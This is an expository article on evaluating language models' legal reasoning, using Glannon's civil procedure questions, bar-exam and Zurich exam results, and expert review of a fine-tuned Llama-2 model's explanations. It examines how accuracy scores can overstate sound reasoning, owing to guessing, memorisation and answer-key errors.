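# Do a Language Model's Correct Legal Answers Show Sound Reasoning? Checking Explanations Against Expert Analysis

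## Legal questions, answers and explanations

A language model that answers a legal question usually gives an answer and an explanation supporting it. Anyone with the answer key can grade the answer, but grading the explanation requires knowledge of the law. The common method is to compare the explanation with the reasoning that a textbook author, an examiner or a court wrote on the same question. A model can pick the right answer and still defend it with a rule that does not exist.

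Several studies of this gap use the same collection of questions on American civil procedure, the rules for non-criminal court cases. These rules cover matters such as which court may hear a case, how late the plaintiff may file, and what the defendant has to answer.

### The civil procedure dataset

Bongard, Held and Habernal (2022), in *The Legal Argument Reasoning Task in Civil Procedure*, built the collection from *The Glannon Guide to Civil Procedure*, a textbook for law students by Joseph Glannon of Suffolk University. Glannon introduces a topic, asks a multiple-choice question about an invented dispute, and then explains why each option is right or wrong. With his permission and the publisher's, Bongard and colleagues divided this material into entries with four main parts: the introduction, the question, one candidate answer with its label (correct or incorrect), and Glannon's analysis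 of that candidate. A program did most of the dividing. The researchers found the labels by hand, because Glannon gives the solutions in running prose, and also manually split his analyses so that each candidate had its own passage. They left out options such as "None of the answers are correct", which cannot be judged in isolation. Each question has three to five options, only one of them correct, so most of the 918 entries contain a wrong answer.

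The dataset comes in two forms. In the original, the solver sees a single candidate answer and judges it right or wrong. SemEval-2024 Task 5, part of a yearly series of competitions in language processing, used this form. On their page, TrustHLT's *SemEval 2024 Task 5* (2023), the organisers told entrants that their models should need only the introduction, the question and the candidate answer. The competition version had 848 entries, and the organisers removed Glannon's analyses from the test portion, according to one entrant's paper, *eagerlearners at SemEval2024 Task 5* (2024). Entrants could therefore compare a model's reasons with Glannon's only on the training and development questions.

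The other form keeps all of a question's options together. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) used 175 questions in this form, each with its legal context and the expert's answer, and had the models choose one option.

The format of a question affects which mistakes a model can make. In one question about time limits, Carson sues Herrera for breach of contract in July 2006, a week before a three-year limit runs out. A year later he asks to add a claim under a consumer protection statute with a two-year limit. A late claim can sometimes "relate back", which means that the court treats it as if it had been filed with the original suit. Two of the four options say that Carson's new claim survives. The other two say that it is too late, one because it does not relate back, the other "even if it relates back". Only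 the last is correct, because the two-year limit had already passed when Carson first sued, so relating back to that day cannot help him. Bongard and colleagues took Legal-BERT, a small classifier that other researchers had trained on legal text, and fine-tuned it on their own data. When they gave it the four options one at a time, it marked all of them as correct. A model that must choose one option cannot contradict itself in that way, though it can still reach the right answer by eliminating the others, without any positive reason for choosing it.

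Carson's question also has two options in which Glannon gives the same outcome but different reasons, and the key accepts only one of them. When an option gives only an outcome, or an incomplete reason, the label does not show whether the argument behind an answer is good or bad.

### A ski accident in Vermont

*Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5* (Chlapanis, Androutsopoulos and Galanis, 2024) prints in full one of Glannon's questions, which illustrates the problem. Whitney, a citizen of Rhode Island, goes skiing in Vermont. He signs a release with his lift ticket that waives his right to sue if the operator's negligence injures him. He comes suddenly upon a bare patch of rocks on an expert trail, falls and is hurt. He sues the operator in federal court in Rhode Island. This is a diversity action, in which a federal court hears a dispute under state law because the parties are citizens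 of different states.

Glannon then tells the reader to assume the following rules. Rhode Island enforces such waivers only if the parties negotiated them individually, while Vermont enforces them without that condition. For accidents, Rhode Island's choice-of-law rule (the rule by which a court decides which state's law governs a dispute) is to apply the law of the place of injury. Vermont's rule is to weigh the interests of the parties and the states, which gives less predictable results. Which state's law would the judge probably apply? The answer matters because Whitney's waiver binds him under Vermont law but probably not under Rhode Island law.

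The full argument has four steps.

1. In a diversity action a federal court applies state law.
2. To find out which state's law, it uses the choice-of-law rules of the state in which it sits. This is the rule of *Klaxon*, a Supreme Court decision of 1941. The court sits in Rhode Island.
3. Rhode Island's rule for accidents selects the law of the place of injury.
4. Whitney's injury happened in Vermont, so Vermont law applies.

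A solver who has never heard of *Klaxon* could reach the same answer by reasoning that Vermont law applies because the accident happened in Vermont. This reasoning skips steps 2 and 3, which connect the place of the accident to the law that governs it. The candidate answer that the dataset labels correct also says the judge would apply Vermont law "because the accident happened in Vermont". That clause is true, and the fact it states is decisive under Rhode Island's assumed rule, but a solver could agree with it just because it sounds natural.

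The two solvers respond differently when a fact changes. If Whitney sues in federal court in Vermont instead, Step 2 leads to Vermont's choice-of-law rule, which weighs interests, and the outcome becomes uncertain. The solver with the shortcut still answers "Vermont law" as confidently as before.

Changing the law does the same, and Rhode Island's law has in fact changed. Its Supreme Court dropped the place-of-injury rule for accidents in 1968, according to the survey *Choice-of-Law Methodologies* (2022), which found only nine American jurisdictions still following the rule. In *Cribb v. Augustyn* (1997, available on FindLaw), the court repeated that it had dropped the rule and described its method as interest-weighing. Glannon's exercise assumes that Rhode Island follows the place-of-injury rule. A solver who ignored that assumption and applied actual Rhode Island law would have to weigh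 interests and might or might not arrive at Vermont law.

### Why the reasons matter in law

In *Klaxon*, Stentor, a New York company, had transferred its business to Klaxon, a Delaware company, in return for a share of the profits. Stentor later sued in federal court in Delaware, saying that Klaxon had not made its best efforts to sell the products, and won $100,000. The trial judge added interest under a New York statute, and the federal appeals court agreed. Without examining Delaware law, it held that the law of the place of performance, New York, governed damages because this was "undoubtedly the better view of the law".

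In *Klaxon Company v. Stentor Electric Manufacturing Co., Inc* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. The justices noted that the appeals court had not cited or discussed any Delaware decision or statute. They held that a federal court in Delaware must follow Delaware's choice-of-law rules, because otherwise state and federal courts in the same state would treat like cases differently depending on where the parties came from. They did not decide whether Stentor should get its interest, but declined to analyse the Delaware cases and sent the matter back.

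Judge Goodrich (1942), in *Stentor Electric Mfg. Co. v. Klaxon Co*, then examined Delaware law for the appeals court. He found no Delaware decision directly on point. But Delaware's courts, relying on the standard treatises, had recently treated the measure of damages in a contract case as governed by the law of the place of performance. He concluded that a Delaware court would reach the same result his own court had reached the first time, and he affirmed the judgment, so Klaxon owed the interest. By the appeals court's own later account, its first outcome had been right, but the Supreme Court had set that ruling aside because of the judges' reasoning.

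A court's reasons also bind later courts, on facts the first court did not have in mind. In *Day & Zimmermann v. Challoner* (1975), which FindLaw reproduces, a howitzer round had exploded too early in Cambodia, and the victims' side sued in federal court in Texas. The appeals court upheld a judgment for them under Texas law. It conceded that Texas choice-of-law rules would certainly have led to Cambodian law for the wrongful death claim, but declined to use those rules. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment, citing *Klaxon*. Justice Blackmun added that the appeals court remained free to find that Texas courts would have applied Texas law, and that the plaintiffs could then win again under that law.

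The judges in the howitzer case took step 2 of the ski argument from the 1941 decision, and that step did not depend on the 1941 dispute over interest on a contract award. A lawyer who has only the answer "Vermont law" has no such reasoning to apply to the next case or defend on appeal.

### Terms for judging an explanation

An *explanation* is the text that a model gives in support of its answer, whether or not the text helped produce the answer. The *expert analysis* is the reasoning of the textbook author, examiner or court that the explanation is compared against. For the ski question, it is Glannon's reasoning. Papers on the dataset use these words inconsistently. For example, *eagerlearners at SemEval2024 Task 5* lists as "Explanation" the data field that Bongard and colleagues call the introduction.

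*Chain-of-thought* is an explanation that a model writes out in steps on the way to its answer. Chlapanis and colleagues use the definition from Wei and colleagues (2023), "intermediate natural language reasoning steps" that lead to the final output. "Lead to" can mean that the steps come before the output or that they cause it, and a reader can see only the order. Because a language model writes from left to right, text that comes before the answer may have produced it, but text that comes after cannot have.

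Reasoning is *sound* when it states the law and the facts correctly and its conclusion follows from them. Judges also justify their decisions by the established facts and the relevant law, according to Medvedeva and McBride (2023), quoted in *LAR-ECHR* (2024), a paper on human rights judgments. The four steps of the ski argument are sound. "The accident happened in Vermont, so Vermont law applies" is unsound because the conclusion does not follow from the one fact given. Adding the premise "Courts always apply the law of the place where the accident happened" would make the conclusion follow, but the argument would still be unsound because there is no such law, and Glannon's own question describes a state with another rule. Mishra and colleagues score soundness by marking each step of an explanation for errors. For textbook questions, the correct law is the law that the question assumes,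 so an explanation that relied on Rhode Island's real interest-weighing rule would count as unsound here, even if it might work well in a Rhode Island court.

*Clarity* means that an expert can see what the model argued and where it went wrong. The false rule about accidents is clear, so a lawyer can quickly reject it. The sentence "Vermont law is appropriate in view of the choice-of-law considerations relevant to the forum" is unclear. It contains no definite mistake, and a reader cannot tell whether the writer applied *Klaxon* or merely knew that some such rule exists. Chlapanis and colleagues wanted short explanations so that experts could spot fallacies easily, but experts cannot check a step that the model leaves out.

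*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and it varies with the reader. Suppose a model writes that Whitney fell on a Vermont slope after signing a release with a Vermont operator, so Vermont has the strongest interest in the case. Most people would accept this explanation, which resembles the weighing of interests that many states now use. A reader who remembers *Klaxon* will notice that it doesn't state Rhode Island's choice-of-law rule.

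*Alignment* with the expert analysis is a judge's finding that an explanation gives the same essential reasons as the expert. (It does not refer here to aligning AI systems with human values.) Chlapanis and colleagues, who had two legal experts compare explanations with Glannon's analyses, present the ski question as an example of success. Their model, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2 from 2023, wrote that the judge would probably apply Vermont law because *Klaxon* requires the local state's choice-of-law rules. Glannon wrote that Rhode Island would not enforce the waiver in a domestic case, but that its choice-of-law rule selects the law of the place of injury. Both make Rhode Island's choice-of-law rule decisive, so it is reasonable to judge them aligned. The two texts still cover different steps. Glannon does not mention *Klaxon* in that passage because he explained it in the introduction.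 The model never states Rhode Island's rule, so its conclusion does not follow from what it wrote. A reader has to supply step 3 from the question, and it is generous to assume that the model did so too.

An explanation can also be sound but differ from the expert's. One could argue that a Rhode Island state court would apply Vermont law to Whitney's fall, and that the federal court must do the same because otherwise the validity of his waiver could depend on which court heard the case. This argument starts from the purpose of *Klaxon* and leaves out how Rhode Island's own law treats waivers, but it is legally correct on Glannon's assumptions. A judge who looks for the essential reason will probably call it aligned, while one who checks for each of Glannon's points may not.

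*Faithfulness* differs from all of these because it concerns the model rather than the law. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Suppose a model has the textbook's answer key in its training data, recalls "Vermont", and then writes out the four steps correctly. Its explanation is sound, clear, plausible and aligned, but unfaithful, because the answer came from recall and not from those steps. The SemEval organisers told human entrants that buying the book and copying the answers was "not a valid solution". Now suppose another model answers "Vermont" because it associates accidents with the law of the place, and writes that Vermont law applies because the accident happened there. Its explanation is faithful but unsound. An expert using Glannon's analysis would pass the first explanation and could well fail the second.

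## How a high score can include unsound answers

If we can say how often a model would be right without sound reasoning, we can roughly estimate from its accuracy alone how many of its explanations an expert would find sound.

### A model of guessing

Suppose that a language model reasons soundly on a share *s* of the questions, and that sound reasoning always leads to the answer in the key. On the other questions the model has no sound argument but still gives the right answer with probability *g*. Its accuracy *A* is then

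*A* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*

and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*A* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

The sound share of the right answers is *s*/*A*.

Chlapanis and colleagues tested their fine-tuned Llama-2 on 185 of Glannon's candidate answers, and it labelled 66.7% of them correctly. With that score, the formula gives an estimate of how many correct labels rested on sound reasoning, but the estimate depends heavily on *g*. If the model was right half the time when it didn't reason soundly (*g* = 0.5), it reasoned soundly on about 33 candidates in 100 and labelled another 33 correctly by luck, so 50% of its correct labels rested on sound reasoning. The share is 67% if *g* = 0.4 and 25% if *g* = 0.6. The 50% estimate matches a direct check by Chlapanis and colleagues, in which two legal experts judged that 8 of 16 explanations for correct answers aligned with Glannon's analysis, but that sample is too small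 to determine *g*.

A solver with a false theory of the law can also label some answers correctly. In another of Glannon's questions, which Bongard and colleagues reprint, Yasuda sues Boyle in an Oregon state court. Boyle moves the case to federal court ("removal") before her answer to the complaint is due, then objects that the court lacks power over her as a defendant ("personal jurisdiction"). Removal does not waive that objection, though Glannon writes that this point has stumped many of his students.

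A solver who believes that removal does waive it would accept the option built on that belief and reject the other four. Three of those four are wrong, so the solver would label three of the five options correctly while relying on a rule that does not exist. In general, a solver who picks one wrong option out of *n* and rejects the rest labels *n* − 2 options correctly, which is 50% for four options and 60% for five. If the solver had to choose a single option, the same mistake would score zero.

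### When most candidates are wrong

In the competition's original development set, only 17 of the 84 candidate answers were correct. A program that labels every answer incorrect therefore scores 79.8%, well above the Llama-2 model's 66.7%. This score is the *majority baseline*, the accuracy from always giving the most common label. In the 2022 test set, 18 of the 91 answers were correct, so the baseline was 80.2%.

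Because of this imbalance, the competition ranked entrants by F1, with accuracy as the secondary measure. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Precision is the share of entries given the label that should have it, and recall is the share of entries that should have the label that receive it. Bongard and colleagues used *macro* F1, which averages the F1 of the two labels with equal weight, even if one label is rare. Chlapanis and colleagues list their own F1 scores in the same column as those macro F1 scores.

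On the development set, the program that labels every answer "incorrect" has a precision of 67/84 and a recall of 1 for that label, which gives an F1 of 0.887. Its F1 for the label "correct" is 0 because it never assigns that label. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.444.

The 2022 results show how far the two measures can differ. Bongard and colleagues fine-tuned Legal-BERT and the general-purpose model BERT on their data. The first row of the table follows from the label counts, and the other rows are their results.

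| Classifier, on 91 test entries | Marked "correct" | Of these, really correct | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "incorrect" | 0 | 0 | 80.2% | 0.445 |
| BERT | 6 | 3 | 80.2% | 0.568 |
| Legal-BERT | 21 | 9 | 76.9% | 0.657 |

Legal-BERT found half of the 18 correct answers but had the lowest accuracy of the three. When Bongard and colleagues trained both classifiers on the question and answer alone, without Glannon's introductions, each had an accuracy of 80.22% and a macro F1 of 0.4451. Both must have labeled all 91 entries "incorrect", because no other set of labels gives those two scores.

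Macro F1 gives a low score to a program that ignores the question, but it measures only whether the labels are correct. Chlapanis and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it scored 0.659 on the competition's slightly different test set. That is level with Legal-BERT, which cannot write explanations.

The imbalance also affects *g*. If four candidates in five are wrong, a solver who says "incorrect" at random a share *q* of the time is right with probability 0.2 + 0.6*q*. Saying "incorrect" a third, a half or two thirds of the time gives the values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 used above. A solver who says it 80% of the time, matching the real proportion, is right 68% of the time. That is higher than the Llama-2 model's accuracy, so the formula gives a negative share of sound answers. If the 185 candidates had roughly this balance, the model's accuracy is compatible with no sound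 reasoning at all. Its macro F1 of 0.559 is slightly better evidence of sound reasoning, since the random solver would get about 0.50.

### Accuracy in 2026

Current models score far higher on legal multiple-choice tests than the Llama-2 model did on Glannon's questions. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, Shin (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the multiple-choice papers of the Japanese bar exam. It scored 171 of 175 points on the 2026 paper, on which successful candidates averaged 126.2, and 173 on the 2024 paper. LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 answered 93.5% of 200 American bar practice questions correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 92.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%. DescrybeLM, the product the headline advertises, answered all 200 correctly.

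Scores on a wider mix of tasks are a little lower. Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard for a large collection of legal tasks, with 88.56% on October 13, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. The tasks include spotting issues, recalling rules and interpreting texts, and not all are multiple choice. The smallest Llama-2 model, which Chlapanis and colleagues started from, scores 51.87% on the same leaderboard.

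Blind guessing explains very few of the right answers when accuracy is 95%. With four options (*g* = 0.25), the formula gives *s* = 0.933, so 98% of the right answers are sound. An expert who read a hundred right answers would expect to find about two lucky guesses.

That result depends on *g* being as low as 0.25. If a model without a sound argument still has a 90% chance of the right answer, perhaps because it has seen most of the questions before, the same 95% accuracy gives *s* = 0.5, and only 53% of its right answers are sound. A high score rules out blind luck as the main explanation, but it is weak evidence against an unsound method that usually works.

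In the American test, a language model also graded each system's reasoning. All four reasoning scores were within 0.6 percentage points of the system's accuracy. ChatGPT 5.2, for instance, got 93.41% for reasoning and 93.5% for answers. These systems may reason well almost exactly when they answer correctly, or the grader may have given credit for reasoning whenever the answer was right. The totals would look the same in both cases.

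Multiple-choice scores can also hide differences between models. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) compared models on Taiwanese legal examinations and found that they differed far more on open questions than on multiple choice. The Chinese model Qwen3-235B got more than twice as many open questions right as GPT-4o.

### Partial knowledge and cues in the options

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in *LEXAM* that lets us test the guessing model. They used 385 questions from law exams at the University of Zurich. Each question has five statements, and each answer option names a combination of them as the true ones. The researchers kept the questions and statements the same but offered 4, 8, 16 or 32 options. Five statements can be true or false in 32 ways, so the 32-option version includes every combination.

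If a model either reasons soundly or guesses blindly, *s* should stay the same as the number of options grows, because sound reasoning leads to the same combination every time. The table shows the accuracy that Fan and colleagues measured for two models from 2024 and 2025, and the value of *s* that the formula gives.

| Options | Blind guess | Gemini 2.5 Pro: accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Pro: *s* | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: *s* |
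|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 68.6% | 58% | 53.7% | 38% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 51.6% | 45% | 36.4% | 27% |
| 16 | 6.25% | 45.2% | 42% | 22.6% | 17% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 35.6% | 34% | 21.8% | 19% |

The estimates fall by far more than the sampling error of two or three points. Some of the drop may occur because long lists of options confuse a model even when its legal reasoning is good. But if Gemini can fully solve about 34% of the questions, then with four options it answered roughly half of the others correctly, twice the rate of blind guessing.

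Partial knowledge would have this effect. Suppose a solver judges four of the five statements correctly and gets the fifth wrong. With all 32 combinations listed as options, the solver chooses its mistaken one. With four options, that combination is usually missing, so the solver takes the closest option. Fan and colleagues drew the wrong options at random, so one can calculate that the right option is closer than any other about 58% of the time. In those cases the solver gets full marks even though its explanation contains a false statement of law.

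In the latest results, on a larger set of the Zurich questions with 16 options each, GPT-5.2 answered 52.5% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 52.4%. A single wrong judgement makes the whole answer wrong far more often when there are 16 options, so these scores are hard to compare directly with the higher bar exam results. Fan and colleagues warn that standard multiple-choice tests may give too optimistic a picture, citing the risks of guessing and "spurious signals".

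Answer options that combine several statements can help a solver in ways that have little to do with each statement's legal merit. Shin had a 27-billion-parameter model specialised in Japanese law judge each statement in an exam question separately, and a program then assembled the answer. This scored between 3 and 14 points lower than letting the model see whole questions and vote over several attempts, with a similar amount of computation. Shin attributes the gap to constraints between the statements, which the model can use only when it sees them together. An exam candidate uses the same kind of constraint when they notice that two statements cannot both be true. This inference is logically valid, but it gives the candidate no legal reason for choosing between the two.

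The wording of an option may also reveal whether it is correct. Bongard and colleagues checked Glannon's questions for this with a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They found little or no sign of it in the training and development sets. On the test set, guessing by similarity beat the expected 24.5% by 9.88 points. That set has only 18 correct answers, so the excess is about two questions and could easily be chance.

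On the Zurich exams, models of every size did worse when a question asked which statements were *incorrect*, and the small ones fell to about the level of random guessing. This is a further hint that the models may not assess each statement on its merits, since a solver who had done so would only need to reverse the selection. Human candidates also misread such questions, however, so the drop may reflect careless reading more than gaps in legal knowledge.

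### Errors that leave the answer unchanged

Two mistakes can together produce a correct answer. In the ski question, a solver might think that Vermont's choice-of-law rule governs because the accident happened in Vermont, and that Vermont follows the place-of-injury rule. Both beliefs are wrong under Glannon's assumptions, but together they lead to Vermont law, which is the answer in the key.

Other mistakes do not affect the conclusion. Shin gives an example from the 2026 Japanese paper, about people who look after someone else's affairs without being asked. His specialised model rejected two statements for good reasons, citing the articles of the Civil Code that contradict them. On another statement it reached the right conclusion but supported it with a Supreme Court docket number that was not in the material it had retrieved and that Shin could not verify. The model received full marks,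 and all four of its attempts at the question gave the same answer. Whether a lawyer should call the whole explanation unsound depends on how much the citation mattered to the argument. In a brief to a court, an invented precedent would be serious even if the point of law were correct.

### Memorised questions

If a model saw a question with its answer during training, *g* for that question is close to 1. This is especially likely for exam questions, because exam authorities publish them with answer keys.

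Shin tested for contamination with Qwen3.8-27B, the open model from which he built his own. The Japanese exam papers of 2019 to 2024 have been public for years, so a model that relied on memory should do better on them than on the 2026 paper. Without access to statutes, the model instead averaged 83.4 points on the papers of 2019 to 2023 and scored 88 on the 2026 paper. But repeated runs of the same system differ by 10 to 16 points, which is enough to hide a modest effect, and Shin writes that the comparison does not prove the absence of contamination.

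The check also provides no direct evidence about Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model that may remember more. Its scores on the 2024 and 2026 papers were only two points apart, but both were so close to the maximum that any benefit from memory would be hard to detect. For the American practice questions, which are sold publicly, LawNext notes that prior exposure "cannot be ruled out" for any of the four systems.

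### Errors in the answer key

Sound reasoning can contradict the answer key when the key is wrong, a case the guessing model leaves out. In one widely used type of legal dataset, the key was wrong most of the time for one label.

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the rights of people who complain to it, and researchers have long trained models to predict its decisions. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) checked a dataset of these cases that Chalkidis and colleagues released in 2019. The training portion has 3,549 cases labelled "non-violation", but only 652 of them (18%) were cases where the court found no violation. The same was true of 382 of the 1,024 cases with that label in the test portion, and 109 of the 690 in the development portion.

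Most of the mislabelled training cases, 2,612 of them, were inadmissible, so the court never decided whether the state had violated anyone's rights. In others, the court had found a violation, but its conclusion lacked the keywords that the dataset's makers had used to identify one. A later dataset, from 2021, was much more accurate, with 726 of its 762 training labels correct.

Because of errors of this kind, a model that wrongly argues that the state respected an applicant's rights gets credit if the court dismissed the case as inadmissible, and a model that recognises a violation expressed in unusual words is marked wrong. Namazov and colleagues built a new dataset of 15,221 violation cases and 1,573 non-violation cases. They used a balanced sample for their experiments, so that always answering "violation" would score 50% instead of 91%.

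Whether an answer matches the answer key can also depend on how one reads the question. Vals AI shows a LegalBench question about where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the notice that starts a lawsuit. One model named Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, mentioned Rule 4 only at the end, and was marked incorrect. Vals AI calls the question tricky because both rules deal with service, but says it is implicitly about notice of a suit. A lawyer who read it more broadly could defend the model's answer. Even a good key can go out of date because, as Bongard and colleagues point out, American civil procedure may change after the textbook's publication.

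To allow for such errors, let *e* be the share of questions on which the key is wrong, and assume that a sound answer never matches a wrong key. Then *A* = *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*g*. For the Llama-2 model with *g* = 0.5, an error rate of 5% raises the estimate of *s* from 33% to 37%. The correction matters more for high scores, because a model whose answers were all sound could then score only 95%. A model that scored 98% on such a test would have to match some of the wrong answers in the key.

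## Experts compare a model's explanations with a textbook author's analysis

The guessing model depends on *g*, which we can't determine from a score. A more direct method is to have lawyers read the model's explanations for its right answers. Chlapanis and colleagues did this in 2024 with a small language model they had trained to explain its answers to Glannon's questions. They also printed six of its explanations in full next to Glannon's analyses, so readers can check the experts' verdicts on them.

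### Training a small model to explain its answers

Chlapanis and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to output only a label, and it got 36.2% of the development answers right. They then used GPT-3.5, a much larger model from OpenAI, as a teacher in two ways.

The researchers first had GPT-3.5 rewrite Glannon's analyses, because he writes for students, at length and with jokes, and they wanted compact text. They gave GPT-3.5 the introduction, the question, the candidate answer and Glannon's analysis, and asked it to explain the label in a "short, formal, clear way". Training Llama-2 on the rewritten analyses raised its accuracy to 65.1%.

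Second, GPT-3.5 used Glannon's questions to write new ones, each about a different dispute involving the same legal concept. It gave each new question four answer options and marked one as correct. In a separate request, it answered the question again and explained each option. The researchers discarded the question if the two answers differed, which happened about 30% of the time. Adding the remaining new questions to the training data brought accuracy to 66.7%.

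This filter catches inconsistency, so it can miss errors that the teacher model makes consistently. In the paper's example of an invented question, modelled on the ski case, a Florida buyer sues a Californian art seller in federal court in Florida. Their contract says that disputes "will be resolved in Arizona", and the correct answer according to GPT-3.5's key is that the court would therefore apply Arizona contract law. But a clause about where to settle disputes does not by itself choose the law that governs them. Under *Klaxon*, a federal court in Florida would start from Florida's choice-of-law rules, which the explanation for that answer never mentions.

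The finished model came 15th of 20 in the competition. It labelled 61.2% of the test answers correctly, against 45.9% for GPT-3.5 when prompted to reason in steps.

### The experts' task

Two people judged the explanations: Philippe Jougleux, an associate professor of law at European University Cyprus, and Helen Bougas, who was studying for a J.D., the main American law degree, at Southern Methodist University. They filled in online forms with eight examples each. Every example included the question, the candidate answer with its true label, Glannon's analysis, and the model's label and explanation.

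The experts checked the model's explanations for 16 candidates it had labelled correctly, and found that eight aligned with Glannon's analysis. For 16 candidates it had labelled wrongly, they instead judged whether the explanations were clear, and found that 12 were. Of these 12, eight showed gaps in legal knowledge and four showed faulty reasoning. In two explanations, the model had confused federal with state courts.

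For the first task, Chlapanis and colleagues asked the experts whether the model's explanation seemed "plausible and consistent with the human explanation", and whether the AI had "truly comprehended" the reasoning. They also asked the experts not to compare the explanation with Glannon's, because the aim was not to find out which was better. An expert could conclude from this that rough consistency was enough. Experts who were unsure what the model had understood could leave the answer blank. The researchers give no more precise criterion for alignment, and they don't report how they combined the two experts' answers or how often the two agreed.

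### A right label with a contradictory reason

In the published example, the model's label is right but its explanation does not align with the textbook author's analysis. Connors, a programmer in the Northern District of Texas, did contract work at home for Ace Corporation, which has its principal place of business in the Northern District of Illinois and an office in Connors's district. Ace refused to pay, saying that he had done only half the work, and Connors sued in federal court in his home district. The candidate answer is that the court could transfer the case to the Northern District of Illinois but probably would not.

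The relevant statute, which Glannon quotes in his introduction, lets a judge transfer a case for the convenience of parties and witnesses and in the interest of justice. The new district must be one where the plaintiff could have brought the case, unless all parties consent. Glannon accepts the candidate answer because the balance favours Texas. Connors did the work and dealt with Ace's employees there, and he wrote the program for Ace's Texas operation. Ace has a local office, and Illinois probably has no more of the witnesses than Texas does.

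The model also labelled the answer correct. It wrote that the court had authority to transfer the case but probably would not, because Illinois would not be "an appropriate venue" (a district that may hear the case) and Connors should have sued in Texas. But Connors had filed in the Texas district. And if Illinois were an improper venue, the court would normally have no authority to send the case there, which contradicts the model's statement that it did. The model did not weigh convenience in its explanation.

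Chlapanis and colleagues attribute this error to a lack of legal knowledge. One could equally call it faulty reasoning, since the model's input included the text of the statute and its conclusion conflicts with that text. Classifying eight of the clear errors as errors of knowledge and four as errors of reasoning involves the same kind of judgement.

### Wrong labels with clear and unclear reasons

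Their example of faulty reasoning is about a deposition, the questioning of a witness under oath before trial. Czonka sues NorthStar for age discrimination after it fires him at 59. His lawyer learns that Roh, one of Czonka's supervisors, has retired and is about to move to South Korea. NorthStar has arranged to depose Roh. The candidate answer is that Czonka's lawyer should prepare fully and cross-examine Roh as if at trial.

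This is correct because a court can admit a deposition as evidence when the witness is unavailable for trial. If Roh stays in South Korea, the deposition will be the lawyer's only chance to cross-examine. The model labelled the answer incorrect. Its explanation was that a plaintiff who plans to call Roh as a witness should save cross-examination for the trial and use the deposition to get the story on the record. That would be sensible if Roh were staying in the country. One of the experts could point out that the explanation didn't account for Roh's departure, which would leave no opportunity to cross-examine at trial.

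Measured by accuracy, the model succeeds on the transfer question even though its explanation contradicts itself, and fails on the deposition question, where its argument is coherent but overlooks one fact.

The printed example of an unclear explanation has a different fault. Maxwell sues Chao for the price of insulating a house and asks the judge to rule before trial that a scribbled note was a valid contract. The candidate answer is that if the note meets the requirements, the judge should rule for Maxwell on that issue alone. Glannon agrees, and adds that Maxwell would still have to prove the rest of his claim. The model wrote that the judge may rule on the contract's validity, and that Maxwell's alternative claim raises separate issues. Both points are close to Glannon's, but the model used them to explain why the answer was incorrect. The experts could not tell what the model was arguing,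 probably because its reasons support the opposite label.

### How strictly the experts judged alignment

Chlapanis and colleagues print two of the eight explanations that the experts judged aligned. One, the ski explanation, omits Rhode Island's own choice-of-law rule, so the reader has to supply a step.

The other is further from Glannon's reasoning. Patterson sues a company over an accident with its delivery driver, Adair, alleging that Adair was an employee and was acting in the scope of his employment. The company admits the first allegation and does not respond to the second. According to the candidate answer, the company has therefore not admitted the second. That is wrong because, under Rule 8(b)(6), an allegation that the defendant fails to deny counts as admitted.

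The model correctly labelled the candidate answer incorrect. It explained that the company's language did not fit Rule 8(b)(6), which it described as requiring a defendant "to deny only a part of the accusation if not admitting the whole". The model cited the right rule but described the content of a neighbouring one. It never mentioned that the answer is wrong because silence counts as an admission, so it is hard to see how its explanation gives the same essential reason as Glannon's. The experts may have been satisfied because the model rejected the answer and cited the same rule as Glannon.

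A judge who required every essential step would reject both printed examples. At most six of the 16 explanations would then count as aligned, and those six are unpublished.

### The missing cells

The experts judged alignment only for right labels and clarity only for wrong ones. Half of the results one would want are therefore missing.

| Model's label | Aligned | Not aligned | Clear | Unclear |
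|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (16) | 8 | 8 | not judged | not judged |
| Wrong (16) | not judged | not judged | 12 | 4 |

Without the missing cells, we can't tell whether an aligned explanation makes a right label more likely. Suppose two thirds of the model's labels are right and half of the right ones have aligned explanations, roughly as in the study. How well alignment indicates a right label then depends on how often wrong labels also have aligned explanations. The percentages below are calculated from these assumptions.

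| Wrong labels with an aligned explanation | Chance the label is right if aligned | Chance the label is right if not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| A quarter | 80% | 57% |
| Half | 67% | 67% |

In the last row, a lawyer who found an explanation aligned would have learned nothing about whether the label was right.

The Maxwell explanation makes nearly the same points as Glannon but ends in the wrong label, so it could well belong in the cell that nobody filled. This casts some doubt on the first row, which one might expect to be close to the truth because good reasons should lead to the right answer. The form for wrong predictions reflected the same expectation, since the experts read there that the model's error had resulted "in an erroneous explanation".

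Later work has the same gap. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), human evaluators rated a model's explanations of why a statute did or did not apply to a case, but only for correct predictions. They found that bad explanations often just paraphrased the statute without using details of the case. The evaluators saw no explanations of wrong predictions, so they could not tell whether those had this fault more often.

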